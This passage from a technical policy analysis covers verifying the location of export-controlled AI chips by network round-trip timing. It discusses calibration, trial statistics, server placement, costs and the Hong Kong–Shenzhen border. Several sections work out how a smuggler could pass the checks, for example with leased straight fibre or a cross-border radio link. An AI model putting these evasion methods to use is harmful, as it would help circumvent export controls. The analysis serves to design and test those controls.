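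The cloud machine is the closest on the map, but its traffic enters the provider's network in a city 200 km away, so it is useless here. The carrier-neutral data centre is the best choice, and the exchange is a good second site if it reaches the chips through a different carrier. If one carrier has a fault or changes its routes, the chips can still pass at the other site. But at the vacuum speed, the chips pass at the carrier-neutral site with only 5 km to spare and fail at the exchange by 15 km. A regulator who insists on that speed would need a closer backup.

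A detour doesn't always rule out a site, since a direct connection to the chip owner's carrier may remove it.

### Calibration

Once the servers are running, they can time one another. Their positions are known, so each pair gives one delay and one true distance. The planner can use these pairs to estimate the path stretch and fixed delay in the placement rule. For example, if servers 20 km apart have an RTT of 0.6 ms and servers 120 km apart have an RTT of 2.6 ms, the extra 100 km costs 2 ms. Perfectly straight fibre would cost 1 ms, so the path stretch is 2. The first 20 km then account for 0.4 ms, leaving 0.2 ms of fixed delay. (A real estimate would use many pairs, and would add the time the chip takes to respond, which servers timing each other don't measure.)

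Calibration can also replace the physical conversion from time to distance with a tighter one. The unsigned proposal would do it roughly like this:

1. Each server pings the others about 20 times and keeps the shortest RTT for each.
2. It plots every pair as a point, with the RTT along the bottom and the distance up the side.
3. It draws a curve of the greatest distance to expect at each RTT, set so that about 95% of the points fall below it.
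4. When a chip replies, the server reads the distance bound off the curve.

Twenty pings are usually enough for at least one to avoid all network queues. If each ping independently had a 10% chance of avoiding them, at least one of 20 would do so 88% of the time. With a 20% chance, the figure is 99%. But pings sent one after another can all meet the same congestion, so the proposal also compares measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

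The calibration curve is tighter than the physical limit because real routes are rarely straight. In one of Ider and Laurent's examples, an RTT of about 20 ms matched distances from 250 to 1,100 km, compared with the physical limit of 2,000 km in fibre. Cho and colleagues used a single speed limit instead of a curve. The fastest pair of anchors in their data implied a speed of 153 km per millisecond, or about 77 km per millisecond of RTT, compared with the 100 km that fibre allows.

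Calibration can greatly narrow the estimated locations of honest machines. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), whose method the proposal adapts, located test machines in the United States. With its calibrated curve, the timing confined 95% of the machines to within 1,000 km of their claimed locations, compared with 67% using the speed of light in fibre.

But passing a test based on the curve doesn't prove that a chip is outside prohibited territory. Suppose a server has 20 calibration pairs with an RTT of about 2 ms. Nineteen are at most 120 km apart, and one, on an unusually direct route, is 150 km apart. The physical limit for that RTT is 200 km. A 95% curve can leave out the longest pair and give a maximum distance of 120 km. If the border is 130 km from the server, a chip 140 km away with an equally direct route could answer in 2 ms and pass despite being on the wrong side.

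A curve that encloses every pair, as Sheng and colleagues' basic curve does, would raise the reading to 150 km and catch that chip. The result still wouldn't be proof, because someone could build or lease a straighter route than any measured between the servers. The 95% describes ordinary routes between servers, while a smuggler can choose an exceptional one, so it doesn't mean that 5% of smuggled chips would pass.

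Under Cho and colleagues' speed limit of 76.5 km per millisecond of RTT, a server with 100 km of clearance passes any chip that replies within 1.31 ms. A smuggler who leased a perfectly straight fibre line with 0.2 ms of fixed delay could meet that limit from 111 km away, or 11 km inside prohibited territory. Eliminating the fixed delay would increase the distance to 131 km. Sheng and colleagues illustrate a correction factor of 1.2 for a version of their curve that discards suspicious points. Applying that factor to this speed limit would raise it to about 92 km per millisecond, which is closer to the speed of straight fibre but still below it.

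A regulator should use the physical limit to clear chips and the calibrated curve to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first. A chip that fails at the physical limit but passes comfortably on the curve probably has an honest owner with a mediocre connection, so chips that fail both should come first. The curve also helps with site confirmation, because the region given by the physical limit is often too large to help much in confirming an address.

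### The acceptance trial

Before relying on a server, the operator should test it with machines at known locations on both sides of the border. These tests show how often chips in permitted territory fail and whether any chips across the border pass.

The machines across the border don't need controlled chips, which would require an export licence. An ordinary computer can measure the network delay, and the testers can add to it the shortest response time they have recorded from a real chip. They should also use the best connection a smuggler could plausibly obtain. A trial over ordinary internet routes might produce no wrong passes simply because those routes are slow.

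If testing across the border is unlawful, the testers can put machines at the same distances in permitted territory. For a server with 100 km of clearance, they would put machines 100 km away and slightly farther in other directions, all of which should fail. This checks the server's clock, recorded position and conversion from time to distance, but not the routes across the border, which may be faster.

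When the test uses the physical limit on signal speed, a wrong pass means there is a fault in the clock, the recorded position, the signature check or the assumption about signal speed. With a calibrated curve, wrong passes can happen even if everything works, and their rate has to be estimated from the trial.

A trial with no wrong passes doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

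(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n trials produces a wrong pass, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n for reasonably large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could therefore be up to about 10% after 30 clean trials, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single wrong pass in 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes Server Location Verification, which uses three servers surrounding a claimed location. In about 200 experiments, it accepted no false claims and rejected 2.4% of honest ones. Under the rule, the true rate of false accepts could still be up to 1.5% if all 200 experiments were attempts to pass from a false location, or up to 3% if only half were. At a 2.4% rejection rate, a country with 10,000 honest chips would produce about 240 false alarms per round of checks,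 unless repeat measurements cleared them.

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent. Twenty pings to one machine make one measurement, and repeating it an hour later over the same cable adds little. An operator might run 300 checks on 10 machines, 30 each. If a machine's location and carrier determine whether it passes, there are only 10 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.) Adding locations and carriers is a better use of the budget than repeating checks on the same machines. The trial should also exclude routes used to fit the curve, since the curve already fits those.

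Even a well-run trial measures the error rate only for the routes the testers chose, and a smuggler can look for a route more likely to produce a wrong pass. If 1% of routes allowed a wrong pass and a smuggler could try 100 of them independently, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%. This is another reason to prefer the physical limit for clearing chips.

### When to calibrate again

The landmark servers should keep timing one another after the trial. RIPE Atlas anchors do so every four minutes (Strachan, 2025), which is often enough to catch a sudden change. When a cable between Sweden and Lithuania broke in November 2024, RTTs between anchors in the two countries rose by about 10 to 20 ms. Stergiopoulos (2025), in *How the Internet Routed Around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, reports that damage to Red Sea cables in September 2025 added about 100 ms between France and India.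 At the fibre rate, the first delay would add 1,000 to 2,000 km to a distance bound, and the second about 10,000 km.

Delays like these make honest chips fail, so the operator should switch to the second site or suspend judgement until the route recovers. Refitting the curve to the damaged network would be a mistake if the damage is temporary. The new curve would match long delays to short distances, so once the cable was working again, distant chips could appear closer than they are.

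Permanent improvements to the network are more dangerous for a calibrated curve. RIPE NCC's *The Role of Internet Exchange Points (IXPs) in the Middle East* (2024) reports that most traffic in the region once had to travel through Europe or Asia, whereas about 15 exchanges now operate in nearly 10 countries. A curve fitted to the old detours would convert a long RTT to a short distance, so after a local exchange opened, a chip across the border could answer much faster and appear closer to the server than it was. The physical limit doesn't have this problem because it depends only on how fast light travels.

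The operator should refit the curve when a new cable or exchange opens, when carriers begin to connect directly, or when a measurement between any two servers falls well above the curve. The operator should also resurvey a data centre that changes carriers, and remeasure the fixed delay after a firmware update that changes the chip's response time. If two servers exchange a reply faster than the physical limit allows, the operator should stop using both until someone has checked their clocks and positions.

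For smaller changes, the alarm threshold should depend on the server's margin. In the survey example, the internet exchange has 25 km to spare, so an increase of 0.25 ms would make the chips fail there. An alarm at 0.1 ms would give the operator some warning. A server with 1,000 km to spare can tolerate an increase of nearly 10 ms. Routine recalibration should also be frequent, because Cho and colleagues judged that their calibration would hold for a day, and the delays on long routes can change within a week.

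## How many servers are needed

A landmark server covers a data centre if the distance bound it measures for the chips there is smaller than the server's clearance. After the site survey, the planner has lists of data centres and candidate server sites, and wants to cover every data centre with as few servers as possible. The planner may want each data centre covered by more than one server, in case one breaks down or reports false times. The number required for each data centre is k.

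Mathematicians know this as the set-cover problem. Let a_ij be 1 if candidate server i covers data centre j and 0 if it doesn't, and let y_i be 1 if the planner builds server i and 0 otherwise. The task is to make the sum of all the y_i as small as possible while keeping

Σ_i a_ij y_i ≥ k for every data centre j

The sum on the left counts the servers that cover data centre j.

### A worked example

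Suppose there are four candidate servers and six data centres, all on the permitted side of a straight border. Data centres A, B and C are 450 to 520 km from the border, D is 230 km from it, and E and F are 110 and 120 km from it. The columns A to F give each distance bound in km at the fibre speed, using the placement rule with a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms. (A real planner would use the survey's measurements.)

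| Server | Clearance | A | B | C | D | E | F | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 280 | 330 | 260 | 360 | 600 | 580 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 560 | 410 | 260 | 110 | 680 | 920 | 900 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 170 | 640 | 680 | 720 | 140 | 140 | 130 | D, E, F |
| 4 | 115 | 740 | 790 | 830 | 250 | 50 | 50 | E, F |

The greedy method repeatedly builds the server that covers the most data centres that still need one. With k = 1, it builds server 1 first, which covers four data centres. Servers 3 and 4 both cover the remaining two, E and F. Server 4 is the better choice because E and F pass there with about 65 km to spare, compared with 30 to 40 km at server 3. The planner therefore builds two servers, which is the minimum because no single candidate covers all six data centres.

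With k = 2, every data centre starts with two empty places, and the greedy method counts how many each server would fill. The planner again builds server 1 first, because it fills four. Servers 2 and 3 would each fill three, so the planner builds both. E and F still have one empty place each, so the planner adds server 4. All four servers are needed, because only servers 1 and 2 cover A, and only servers 3 and 4 cover E.

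At the vacuum speed of light, all the bounds grow by half, and none of the four candidate sites covers A or D. The planner would have to survey new sites to cover those two.

The greedy method can choose more servers than necessary. Suppose six data centres form two groups of three, and each group has a server that covers all of it. If a third server covers two data centres from each group, the greedy method chooses that one first and then still needs the other two, so it uses three servers when two would have been enough. For n data centres, it never chooses more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum, which is 2.45 times for six and about 5.2 times for 100. With four candidates, the planner can check all 16 combinations, and for a few dozen, standard optimisation software can usually find the true minimum. The greedy method is still useful for a first estimate.

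### Data centres near borders drive the count

In the example, server 1 covers four data centres that are up to 290 km apart. Data centres E and F are only about 32 km apart, but they need a server of their own because they are close to the border. Without E and F, one server would be enough for k = 1.

To see how quickly the count rises near a border, suppose data centres are spread evenly along a line parallel to it, B km away. A server covers the longest stretch of that line if it stands slightly behind it. Moving back adds clearance, and at first it barely lengthens the routes to the far ends. If the server is h km behind the line, a data centre l km along it passes when

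f√(h² + l²) + 100t < B + h

where f is the path stretch and t the fixed delay. The value of h that makes l largest is (B − 100t)/(f² − 1), and the server then covers a stretch of this length:

2(B − 100t) / √(f² − 1)

For a line 100 km from the border, with the usual values of f and t, the best place is 27 km behind the line. The server covers 92 km of it, compared with 80 km if it stands on the line. For the vacuum speed, the planner replaces f with 1.5f and 100t with 150t. A line of data centres 1,000 km long would need this many servers for k = 1:

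| Distance from border | Servers (fibre) | Servers (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 | 4 |
| 200 km | 5 | 9 |
| 100 km | 11 | 21 |
| 50 km | 29 | 71 |

Data centres cluster in and around cities, and a stretch of border with no data centres nearby needs no servers. The number of servers needed therefore depends mostly on how many separate clusters lie within a couple of hundred kilometres of prohibited territory.

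Land area matters much less. Australia covers about 7.7 million square kilometres, but one server in Sydney could rule out China for every large Australian city. Sydney is roughly 7,300 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China. Perth, on the opposite coast, is about 3,300 km from Sydney, so the placement rule gives a distance bound of about 6,600 km, which is less than the distance to Hainan. With the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound would be about 9,900 km, and Perth would need a server too.

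The IAPS report estimates that several servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but that one server would cover only a major city or a subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. The unsigned proposal that builds on the report recommends particularly dense coverage where Taiwan faces China and where South Korea borders North Korea.

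The number of chips hardly affects the number of servers needed. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's location tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If each GPU answered 20 timings a day, the network would handle about 23 exchanges per second, well within the capacity of one ordinary server.

### Allowing for servers that lie

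A dishonest server can report a short RTT for a smuggled chip, or a long RTT or none at all for one that has not been smuggled. Guarding against the first takes a different number of servers than guarding against the second.

Suppose up to d of the servers that cover a data centre might be dishonest. They could supply d false passes, so the regulator should require d + 1 passes before accepting a chip. They could also withhold their passes from an honest chip, which would then need passes from d + 1 honest servers. The data centre therefore needs 2d + 1 servers in all, which is three to tolerate one dishonest server and five to tolerate two.

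With two servers (k = 2), the regulator can prevent only one of the two errors a dishonest server could cause. If a chip must pass at both servers, one dishonest server can't clear a smuggled chip, but it can fail every honest one. Accepting a pass at either server protects honest chips but lets a dishonest server clear smuggled ones.

In the worked example, each data centre has exactly two candidates in range, so tolerating one server that reports false times requires more sites. New servers for A, B and C could go anywhere in a wide area. For E, which is 110 km from the border, a new server must be within about 90 km in the most favourable direction and much closer in most others. IAPS notes that placing many servers near each location would significantly raise the cost, since they would need to be in several places within each city of interest. The servers also need independent operators,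 because one operator could falsify the times at all of its servers.

When the regulator overlaps several circles, a single false round-trip time can exclude the chip's true location. The unsigned proposal adapts BFT-PoLoc, a method from Sheng and colleagues that is designed to handle this problem. BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working when some of its components send false information. According to the proposal, the method stays accurate when a fraction of the servers are compromised.

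A simple way to tolerate up to d dishonest servers out of n is to keep every point that lies inside at least n − d of the n circles. The chip is inside every honest server's circle, so the remaining region always includes its true location. This region is larger because the regulator can no longer rely on the smallest circle alone. With 2d + 1 servers, every remaining point is inside at least one honest server's circle, but that circle could be the widest one. Restoring the original precision requires additional servers close to the chip.

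### What the network would cost

Based on initial investigations, IAPS estimates that several dozen servers at most would be needed worldwide, but it doesn't list the sites. Its "extremely tentative" estimates are $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. It says the whole scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

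Those figures are consistent for a small network. Running 36 servers for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000. But at the highest prices, $1 million pays for only 44 servers over three years, or 28 over five. A network with three servers for every data centre near a border could easily need more than that.

Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million for the firmware. They cite the 2024 IAPS report, but that range isn't in it. It probably comes from a different IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports as 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Multiplying those numbers gives the same range.

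The two estimates differ in both the number of servers and the price of each. This table takes "several dozen" to mean 36 and leaves out the set-up costs:

| Estimate | Servers | Yearly cost per server | Yearly cost of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS (2024) | 36 | $2,000–$6,500 | $72,000–$234,000 |
| Estimate reported by Transformer | 100–500 | $25,000 | $2.5 million–$12.5 million |

The second network costs about 35 times as much as the first at the low end and 53 times as much at the high end. At the low end, most of the difference comes from the price per server, which is 12.5 times as high. At the high end, most of it comes from having 14 times as many servers.

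Transformer doesn't break down the $25,000. The 2024 prices cover a machine and its place in a data centre, but not the work of writing the software, responding to faults and keeping intruders out. One engineer who costs $200,000 a year would add more than $5,000 a year per server to a network of 36. The 2024 running costs are therefore probably too low for a network that regulators rely on for evidence, although they might be enough for a pilot.

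The higher count may reflect a more ambitious purpose. AI Frontiers says that previous research achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 servers, and that a network aimed at countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper. The several dozen servers in the 2024 report are only for exclusion tests. Even for those tests, tripling 36 servers to allow for one server reporting false timings in every location gives 108, close to the bottom of the later range. Tripling would be more than necessary far from any border, where the same few servers can cover a whole continent.

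Either network is cheap compared with the chips. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,500 per chip, so $12.5 million would buy roughly 330 of them. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave a border cluster without a server. Finding enough independent sites close to the chips may be harder than paying for the servers.

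### Earlier experiments with fewer and more servers

Several research groups have used different numbers of servers to test how well timing locates ordinary computers. Most of this work is from 2022 to 2024, and little of it concerns borders.

VerLoc, a system that Kohls and Diaz described in 2022, verifies the locations of machines in a decentralised network. According to the unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS report, VerLoc was accurate to within 100 km in Europe using 80 servers drawn from a network of 3,500. The proposal also describes this as a median error of under 100 km, so up to half of the errors could have been larger. That may be accurate enough to tell Spain from Poland, but a regulator checking chips near a border needs an error limit that holds for every chip.

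According to the proposal, BFT-PoLoc achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 servers. If the servers were spread evenly, there would be about one for every 18,000 square kilometres of the contiguous United States, compared with one for every 125,000 for VerLoc, making the American network about seven times as dense. Some of the extra servers may have helped BFT-PoLoc tolerate dishonest ones, but we can't tell from this comparison how many did, because the two systems also used different methods on different networks.

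"Similar precision" should also be read carefully. In the results from Sheng and colleagues described earlier, the calibrated curve confined 95% of test machines to within 1,000 km of their claimed locations. Both statements can be true if 100 km is a typical error and 1,000 km covers most of the larger ones. The larger errors matter more for a data centre 200 km from a border, because they could place it on the wrong side.

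Cho and colleagues studied how many servers a network could do without. They started with the 780 RIPE Atlas anchors running in December 2022 and used them to check 559 commercial VPN servers, whose operators have an incentive to exaggerate how many countries they cover. For each VPN server, the test asked whether it could be in the country its operator claimed. The researchers repeated the test with smaller sets of anchors and counted how often the answers matched those from all 780:

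| How the anchors were chosen | Anchors | Same answer as all 780 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 90% |
| At random | 50 | 95% |
| At random | 180 | 97.5% |
| For variety of network, then distance apart | 213 | 99.46% |
| First 100 at random, then for variety of network and distance apart | 280 | 100% |

(The paper's abstract says that full agreement takes 32% of the anchors, but 280 is 36%.)

The first few servers produced most of the agreement. Random selection reached full agreement only when it used the whole pool, presumably because smaller selections missed anchors close to particular VPN servers. The result for 280 servers comes from a single partly random set, and the paper warns that another set of the same size might miss an important anchor. A method with no random start needed 384 servers.

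Choosing one anchor per country gave 96 anchors and 93.9% agreement, compared with 96.3% for the same number chosen at random. Cho and colleagues suggest that one per country leaves too few anchors in large countries. One server per country would also be a poor rule for exclusion tests, because a country far from prohibited territory may need none of its own, while one next to it may need several.

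The savings don't carry over directly to AI chips, because removing servers causes opposite errors in the two tests. Cho and colleagues' test accepts the operator's claim unless some anchor receives a reply too quickly for the claim to be true, so removing anchors can only let more false claims through. An exclusion test fails a chip unless some server receives a reply quickly enough to clear it, so removing servers causes more legitimate chips to fail but never clears a smuggled one.

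A regulator who wants to use fewer servers without rejecting compliant chips should keep the ones closest to the data centres, even if they are all in one region. Cho and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that a few servers near the target are enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres.

### The tests on rented AI chips

Alpay and Alpay provide more recent evidence from June 2026, and their targets were machines with AI chips. They ran three tests:

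| Machine | Servers that answered | Tightest circle | Distance from claimed site | Result for false locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in Sofia | 30 anchors | 3,168 km | Not given | Rejected 9, accepted Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 probes | 298 km | 270 km | Rejected all 11 |
| B200 | 169 probes | 79 km | 44 km | Rejected all 11 |

The B200's total of 169 probes includes the one with the impossible RTT. The analysis looked for a location consistent with the most probes, which excluded that probe and left 168.

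The estimate was 44 km from the data centre the provider named, but a regulator who didn't already trust the provider could rely only on the circle, which allows the machine to be anywhere within 79 km of the nearest probe. For the V100, the estimate was 270 km from the claimed site, even though almost as many probes answered.

Alpay and Alpay attribute the difference to probe density, since the nearest reliable probe to the V100 was further away. That fits the placement rule, which suggests a server about 30 km away for a circle of 79 km and about 139 km away for a circle of 298 km. But a slow connection could produce the same pattern, and two machines on different networks aren't enough to separate the two causes. A better experiment would keep one machine fixed and remove the nearest probes one at a time. The existing measurements would allow something close to this, because Alpay and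 Alpay give public identifiers for both.

The tests say little about borders. The paper lists the false locations only for the Sofia test, and they are Sydney, Buenos Aires, Singapore, São Paulo, Tokyo, San Francisco, Johannesburg, Mumbai, New York and Reykjavik. The closest to Sofia is Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. (The text counts 11 false locations in this test, but the list has ten, and the eleventh entry is Sofia itself.)

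If the V100 and B200 tests used similarly distant cities, rejecting all 11 was easy, because a circle with a radius of 298 km is enough to reject any city on another continent. A false location 50 or 100 km from the true one would have been more informative. The B200's tightest circle could not have ruled out a city 70 km from the nearest probe, even if that city was across a border.

### Where the 20-mile figure comes from

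In November 2026, Voltgrid News reported that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, and so can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart. Voltgrid took the number from the news site Tech Times, which attributed it to CSET. The figure probably comes from CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published that autumn, which assesses how well different location verification methods work.

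The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, gives a larger figure, a median error of about 60 miles (97 km). This may come from VerLoc, since the unsigned proposal reports VerLoc's median error as under 100 km. The think tank calls this precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is too optimistic for places like Gdańsk, which is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, because half of the errors are larger than the median.

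IAPS cites a 2023 study in which the median error was under 10 km with excellently placed servers. This doesn't necessarily contradict a best case of 20 miles, because the distance provable from timing can be several times larger than the error in a calibrated estimate of an honest machine's position.

If the 20 miles is a distance bound, it requires an RTT of at most 0.32 ms when calculated at the fibre speed. With a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, the server would have to be within 6 km of the chip. If the bound is calculated at the vacuum speed instead, the server would have to be within about 700 metres. A network could achieve that at a few important data centres by installing a server at or beside each one, but a few dozen servers could not provide it worldwide.

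## Hong Kong and Shenzhen

Hong Kong is a Chinese territory with its own customs and legal systems, and Shenzhen is the mainland city just across its northern border. A server anywhere in Hong Kong is so close to the mainland that the placement rule barely works there. This matters less for US export controls than it might seem, because BIS treats both cities as part of China.

### Where the law draws the line

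The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate destinations, as one of its archived pages shows. On 23 December 2020, BIS removed Hong Kong from its list of destinations, explaining in *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) that the US government could no longer distinguish exports to Hong Kong from exports to the mainland. Hong Kong has since counted as part of China and belongs to the same country groups, including D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo.

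Hong Kong still counts as part of China for export-control purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's list of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, has no entry for Hong Kong. Macau has its own entry, but the rules for AI chips group it with the D:5 countries.

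The most advanced chips therefore need a licence to enter Hong Kong, as they do to enter Shenzhen. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* also requires a licence for transfers within a country, meaning changes of end user or end use. In January 2026, BIS began to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China case by case, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption of denial for transfers within China. A Hong Kong company would probably be refused a licence to sell its H200s, whether the buyer was in Shenzhen or Hong Kong. If the company moved the chips to its own building in Shenzhen and used them as before, that might not count as a transfer, and whether the move was allowed would depend on the terms of its licence.

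Checking which side of this border a chip is on is useful only to someone with another reason to distinguish Hong Kong from the mainland. For example, a licence might name a Hong Kong site. Applicants under the January rule already have to describe the buyer's physical security, so requiring the chips to stay in a particular building would be a small addition. A company might also choose to keep its chips off the mainland.

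Governments other than the United States may also care about the border, since Hong Kong still runs its own customs and export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing is withholding approval for large-scale imports. Timing can't locate these chips while they are in storage.

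### How little room there is

Four of Hong Kong's main data-centre districts are Tsuen Wan and Sha Tin, which are nearer the northern border, and Chai Wan and Tseung Kwan O, in the south-east. For the two south-eastern districts, the nearest mainland territory is Dangan Island to the south, which belongs to the mainland city of Zhuhai and is closer than Shenzhen.

The table gives each district's clearance and the RTT that a chip there would have to stay below. The last column gives the coverage radius at the fibre speed, assuming the usual path stretch of 2 and fixed delay of 0.2 ms. The distances come from a map and could be off by a kilometre or two, depending on the building.

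| District | Nearest mainland territory | Clearance | RTT must be under (fibre) | RTT must be under (vacuum) | Coverage radius (fibre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuen Wan | Shenzhen | 16 km | 0.16 ms | 0.11 ms | None |
| Sha Tin | Shenzhen | 17 km | 0.17 ms | 0.11 ms | None |
| Chai Wan | Dangan Island | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms | 2.5 km |
| Tseung Kwan O | Dangan Island | 27 km | 0.27 ms | 0.18 ms | 3.5 km |

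A regulator might reasonably ignore Dangan Island, which has few inhabitants and is an unlikely place for a data centre. That would raise the clearance to about 31 km for Chai Wan and 29 km for Tseung Kwan O, but it wouldn't help Tsuen Wan or Sha Tin. With Dangan included, all of Hong Kong is less than 30 km from mainland territory. At the vacuum speed, a fixed delay of 0.2 ms adds 30 km to the distance bound, so no server in Hong Kong could show that a chip with that delay was outside the mainland. The 20-mile (32 km) best case attributed to CSET is also too coarse for Hong Kong.

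It would be even harder to show that chips in the Hong Kong–Shenzhen Innovation and Technology Park are outside the mainland. The park occupies a loop of land beside the Shenzhen River, within about a kilometre of the mainland. Even with a server next to the chip, the reply would have to arrive within 10 microseconds, assuming signals travel at the fibre speed. Foster's target for his on-site module is also 10 microseconds, which leaves no margin.

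A fixed delay of 0.2 ms is realistic. An ordinary ping between two machines in the same building often takes 0.1 to 0.3 ms, mostly because of network cards and software. This delay alone could use up the whole allowance for a chip in Tsuen Wan before it signed anything. If the timed exchange included a one-millisecond signature, the circle would cover Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Macau.

The vacuum speed is probably the right one here, because a radio link between the two cities would be short. Suppose someone puts a chip just inside Shenzhen, 16 km from a Tsuen Wan server, and connects it by radio. There are hills in between, but radio towers could be built on them. The signal would take 0.107 ms to go out and back. A server that assumed the fibre speed would convert that time into a distance of 10.7 km and pass the chip, provided the equipment added less than about 0.05 ms.

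### Why slow traffic across the border isn't proof

Ordinary internet traffic can make the two cities look much farther apart than they are. Zhu, Man and colleagues (2020) measured international internet performance in 29 countries and regions and found it surprisingly low in six, five in Africa and the other mainland China. In mainland China, performance also differed greatly between incoming and outgoing traffic.

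The hosting company Jtti gives an extreme example of a ping from Shanghai to Hong Kong that travels via Beijing and Los Angeles and takes at least 150 ms. That route is roughly 23,000 km long, so a round trip along it would take about 230 ms in fibre. If the 150 ms is right, the reply must return by a shorter route.

Better connections are easy to buy. DMIT, another hosting company, advertises an average of 15 ms to the mainland from Kwai Chung, next to Tsuen Wan, over premium links run by Chinese carriers. A reply from Beijing takes nearly 20 ms even through straight fibre, so the average must be weighted towards nearer places. The cloud company Zenlayer advertises 1 ms to Shenzhen in *Hong Kong Data Center*, without explaining how it measured this. The figure is plausible because the placement rule predicts 1 ms for two places 40 km apart, and most of Hong Kong's data centres are closer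 than that to central Shenzhen.

| Connection | Advertised or reported RTT | Distance bound (fibre) |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai to Hong Kong, ordinary line (Jtti) | 150 ms or more | 15,000 km or more |
| Hong Kong to the mainland, premium links (DMIT) | 15 ms on average | 1,500 km |
| Hong Kong to Shenzhen (Zenlayer) | 1 ms | 100 km |

The three rows have different endpoints, so they don't isolate the effect of the carrier. But the last row shows that a chip in Shenzhen on Zenlayer's connection would answer in about 1 ms. A planner who saw only the ordinary traffic could set a cutoff of, say, 5 ms and wrongly conclude that this chip was in Hong Kong.

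A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem, because a chip in Hong Kong can be about as far from the server as a chip in Shenzhen that is falsely reported to be in Hong Kong. For a server in Tsuen Wan, the placement rule predicts an RTT of 0.56 ms for a chip in Chai Wan, about 18 km away, and 0.6 ms for a chip in Futian, in central Shenzhen, about 20 km away. If the owner of the Futian chip leases a straighter line and reduces the path stretch to 1.3, its RTT falls to 0.46 ms, which is lower than the Chai Wan chip's.

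Leasing such a line wouldn't take unusual resources. Zenlayer's *About China* describes private links between Hong Kong and the mainland as the company's default arrangement for cross-border traffic. *Data Centers in Hong Kong*, from the hosting company Servers.com, lists among the company's routes a land cable called Suigang, a name that combines the Chinese abbreviations for Guangzhou and Hong Kong. Equinix (2026) has connected its newest Hong Kong data centre directly to the innovation park on the border, and markets the data centre as a gateway for running AI workloads on both sides. At the dark-fibre prices IAPS quotes, a 40 km route would rent for about $2,500 to $37,000 a month, and the higher figure is roughly the price of one smuggled chip.

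A calibrated curve could also place the Futian chip in Hong Kong, because in ordinary traffic, RTTs below a millisecond may occur only between machines that are both in Hong Kong.

More distant servers can't separate the cities either. From Singapore, central Shenzhen is only 15 to 20 km farther than Hong Kong's data-centre districts, which adds less than 0.2 ms in straight fibre. Hats Network's *Hong Kong Ping & Network Latency (HKG)* lists 50 pings from Singapore to Hong Kong, with RTTs from 30.29 to 33.37 ms. Taking the minimum removes most of that variation, but not the differences between carriers' routes.

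### What would work at the border

Only a server inside each data centre, connected to the chips by a short cable, is likely to work. The chips would also need to give the quick reply described earlier, with the signature outside the timed exchange.

If this gets the fixed delay down to 0.05 ms, the distance bound for a chip beside the server is 5 km at the fibre speed and 7.5 km at the vacuum speed. At the vacuum speed, chips in Tsuen Wan would pass with 8.5 km to spare, and chips in Tseung Kwan O with 19.5 km. Nobody has published a response time that short for an AI chip, so a planner would have to measure one before promising anything to a regulator.

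With the same fixed delay, one server could in principle cover several neighbouring buildings. Its vacuum-speed coverage radius would be about 2.8 km in Tsuen Wan and 6.5 km in Tseung Kwan O. But the buildings would need a direct cable between them. The original site of HKIX, the city's main internet exchange, is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Sha Tin, about 16 km from the Tseung Kwan O data centres. If two neighbours in Tseung Kwan O exchanged traffic there, each message would travel at least 32 km each way. Even without any fixed delay, the distance bound would be at least 32 km, which exceeds the 27 km clearance.

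Inspectors would still have to confirm that the on-site server hadn't moved. Few licences are likely to depend on which side of this border a chip is on, so having the inspectors check the chips too may cost less than building the quick reply for Hong Kong alone.

If a licence names a Hong Kong site, an ordinary server in the city could still detect a chip's move to most of the mainland, but not to Shenzhen. A chip that answers the server within 1 ms is within 100 km at the fibre speed. It could be in Shenzhen, but not in central Guangzhou, about 130 km away, or in Shanghai or Beijing.

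### Ruling out both cities at once

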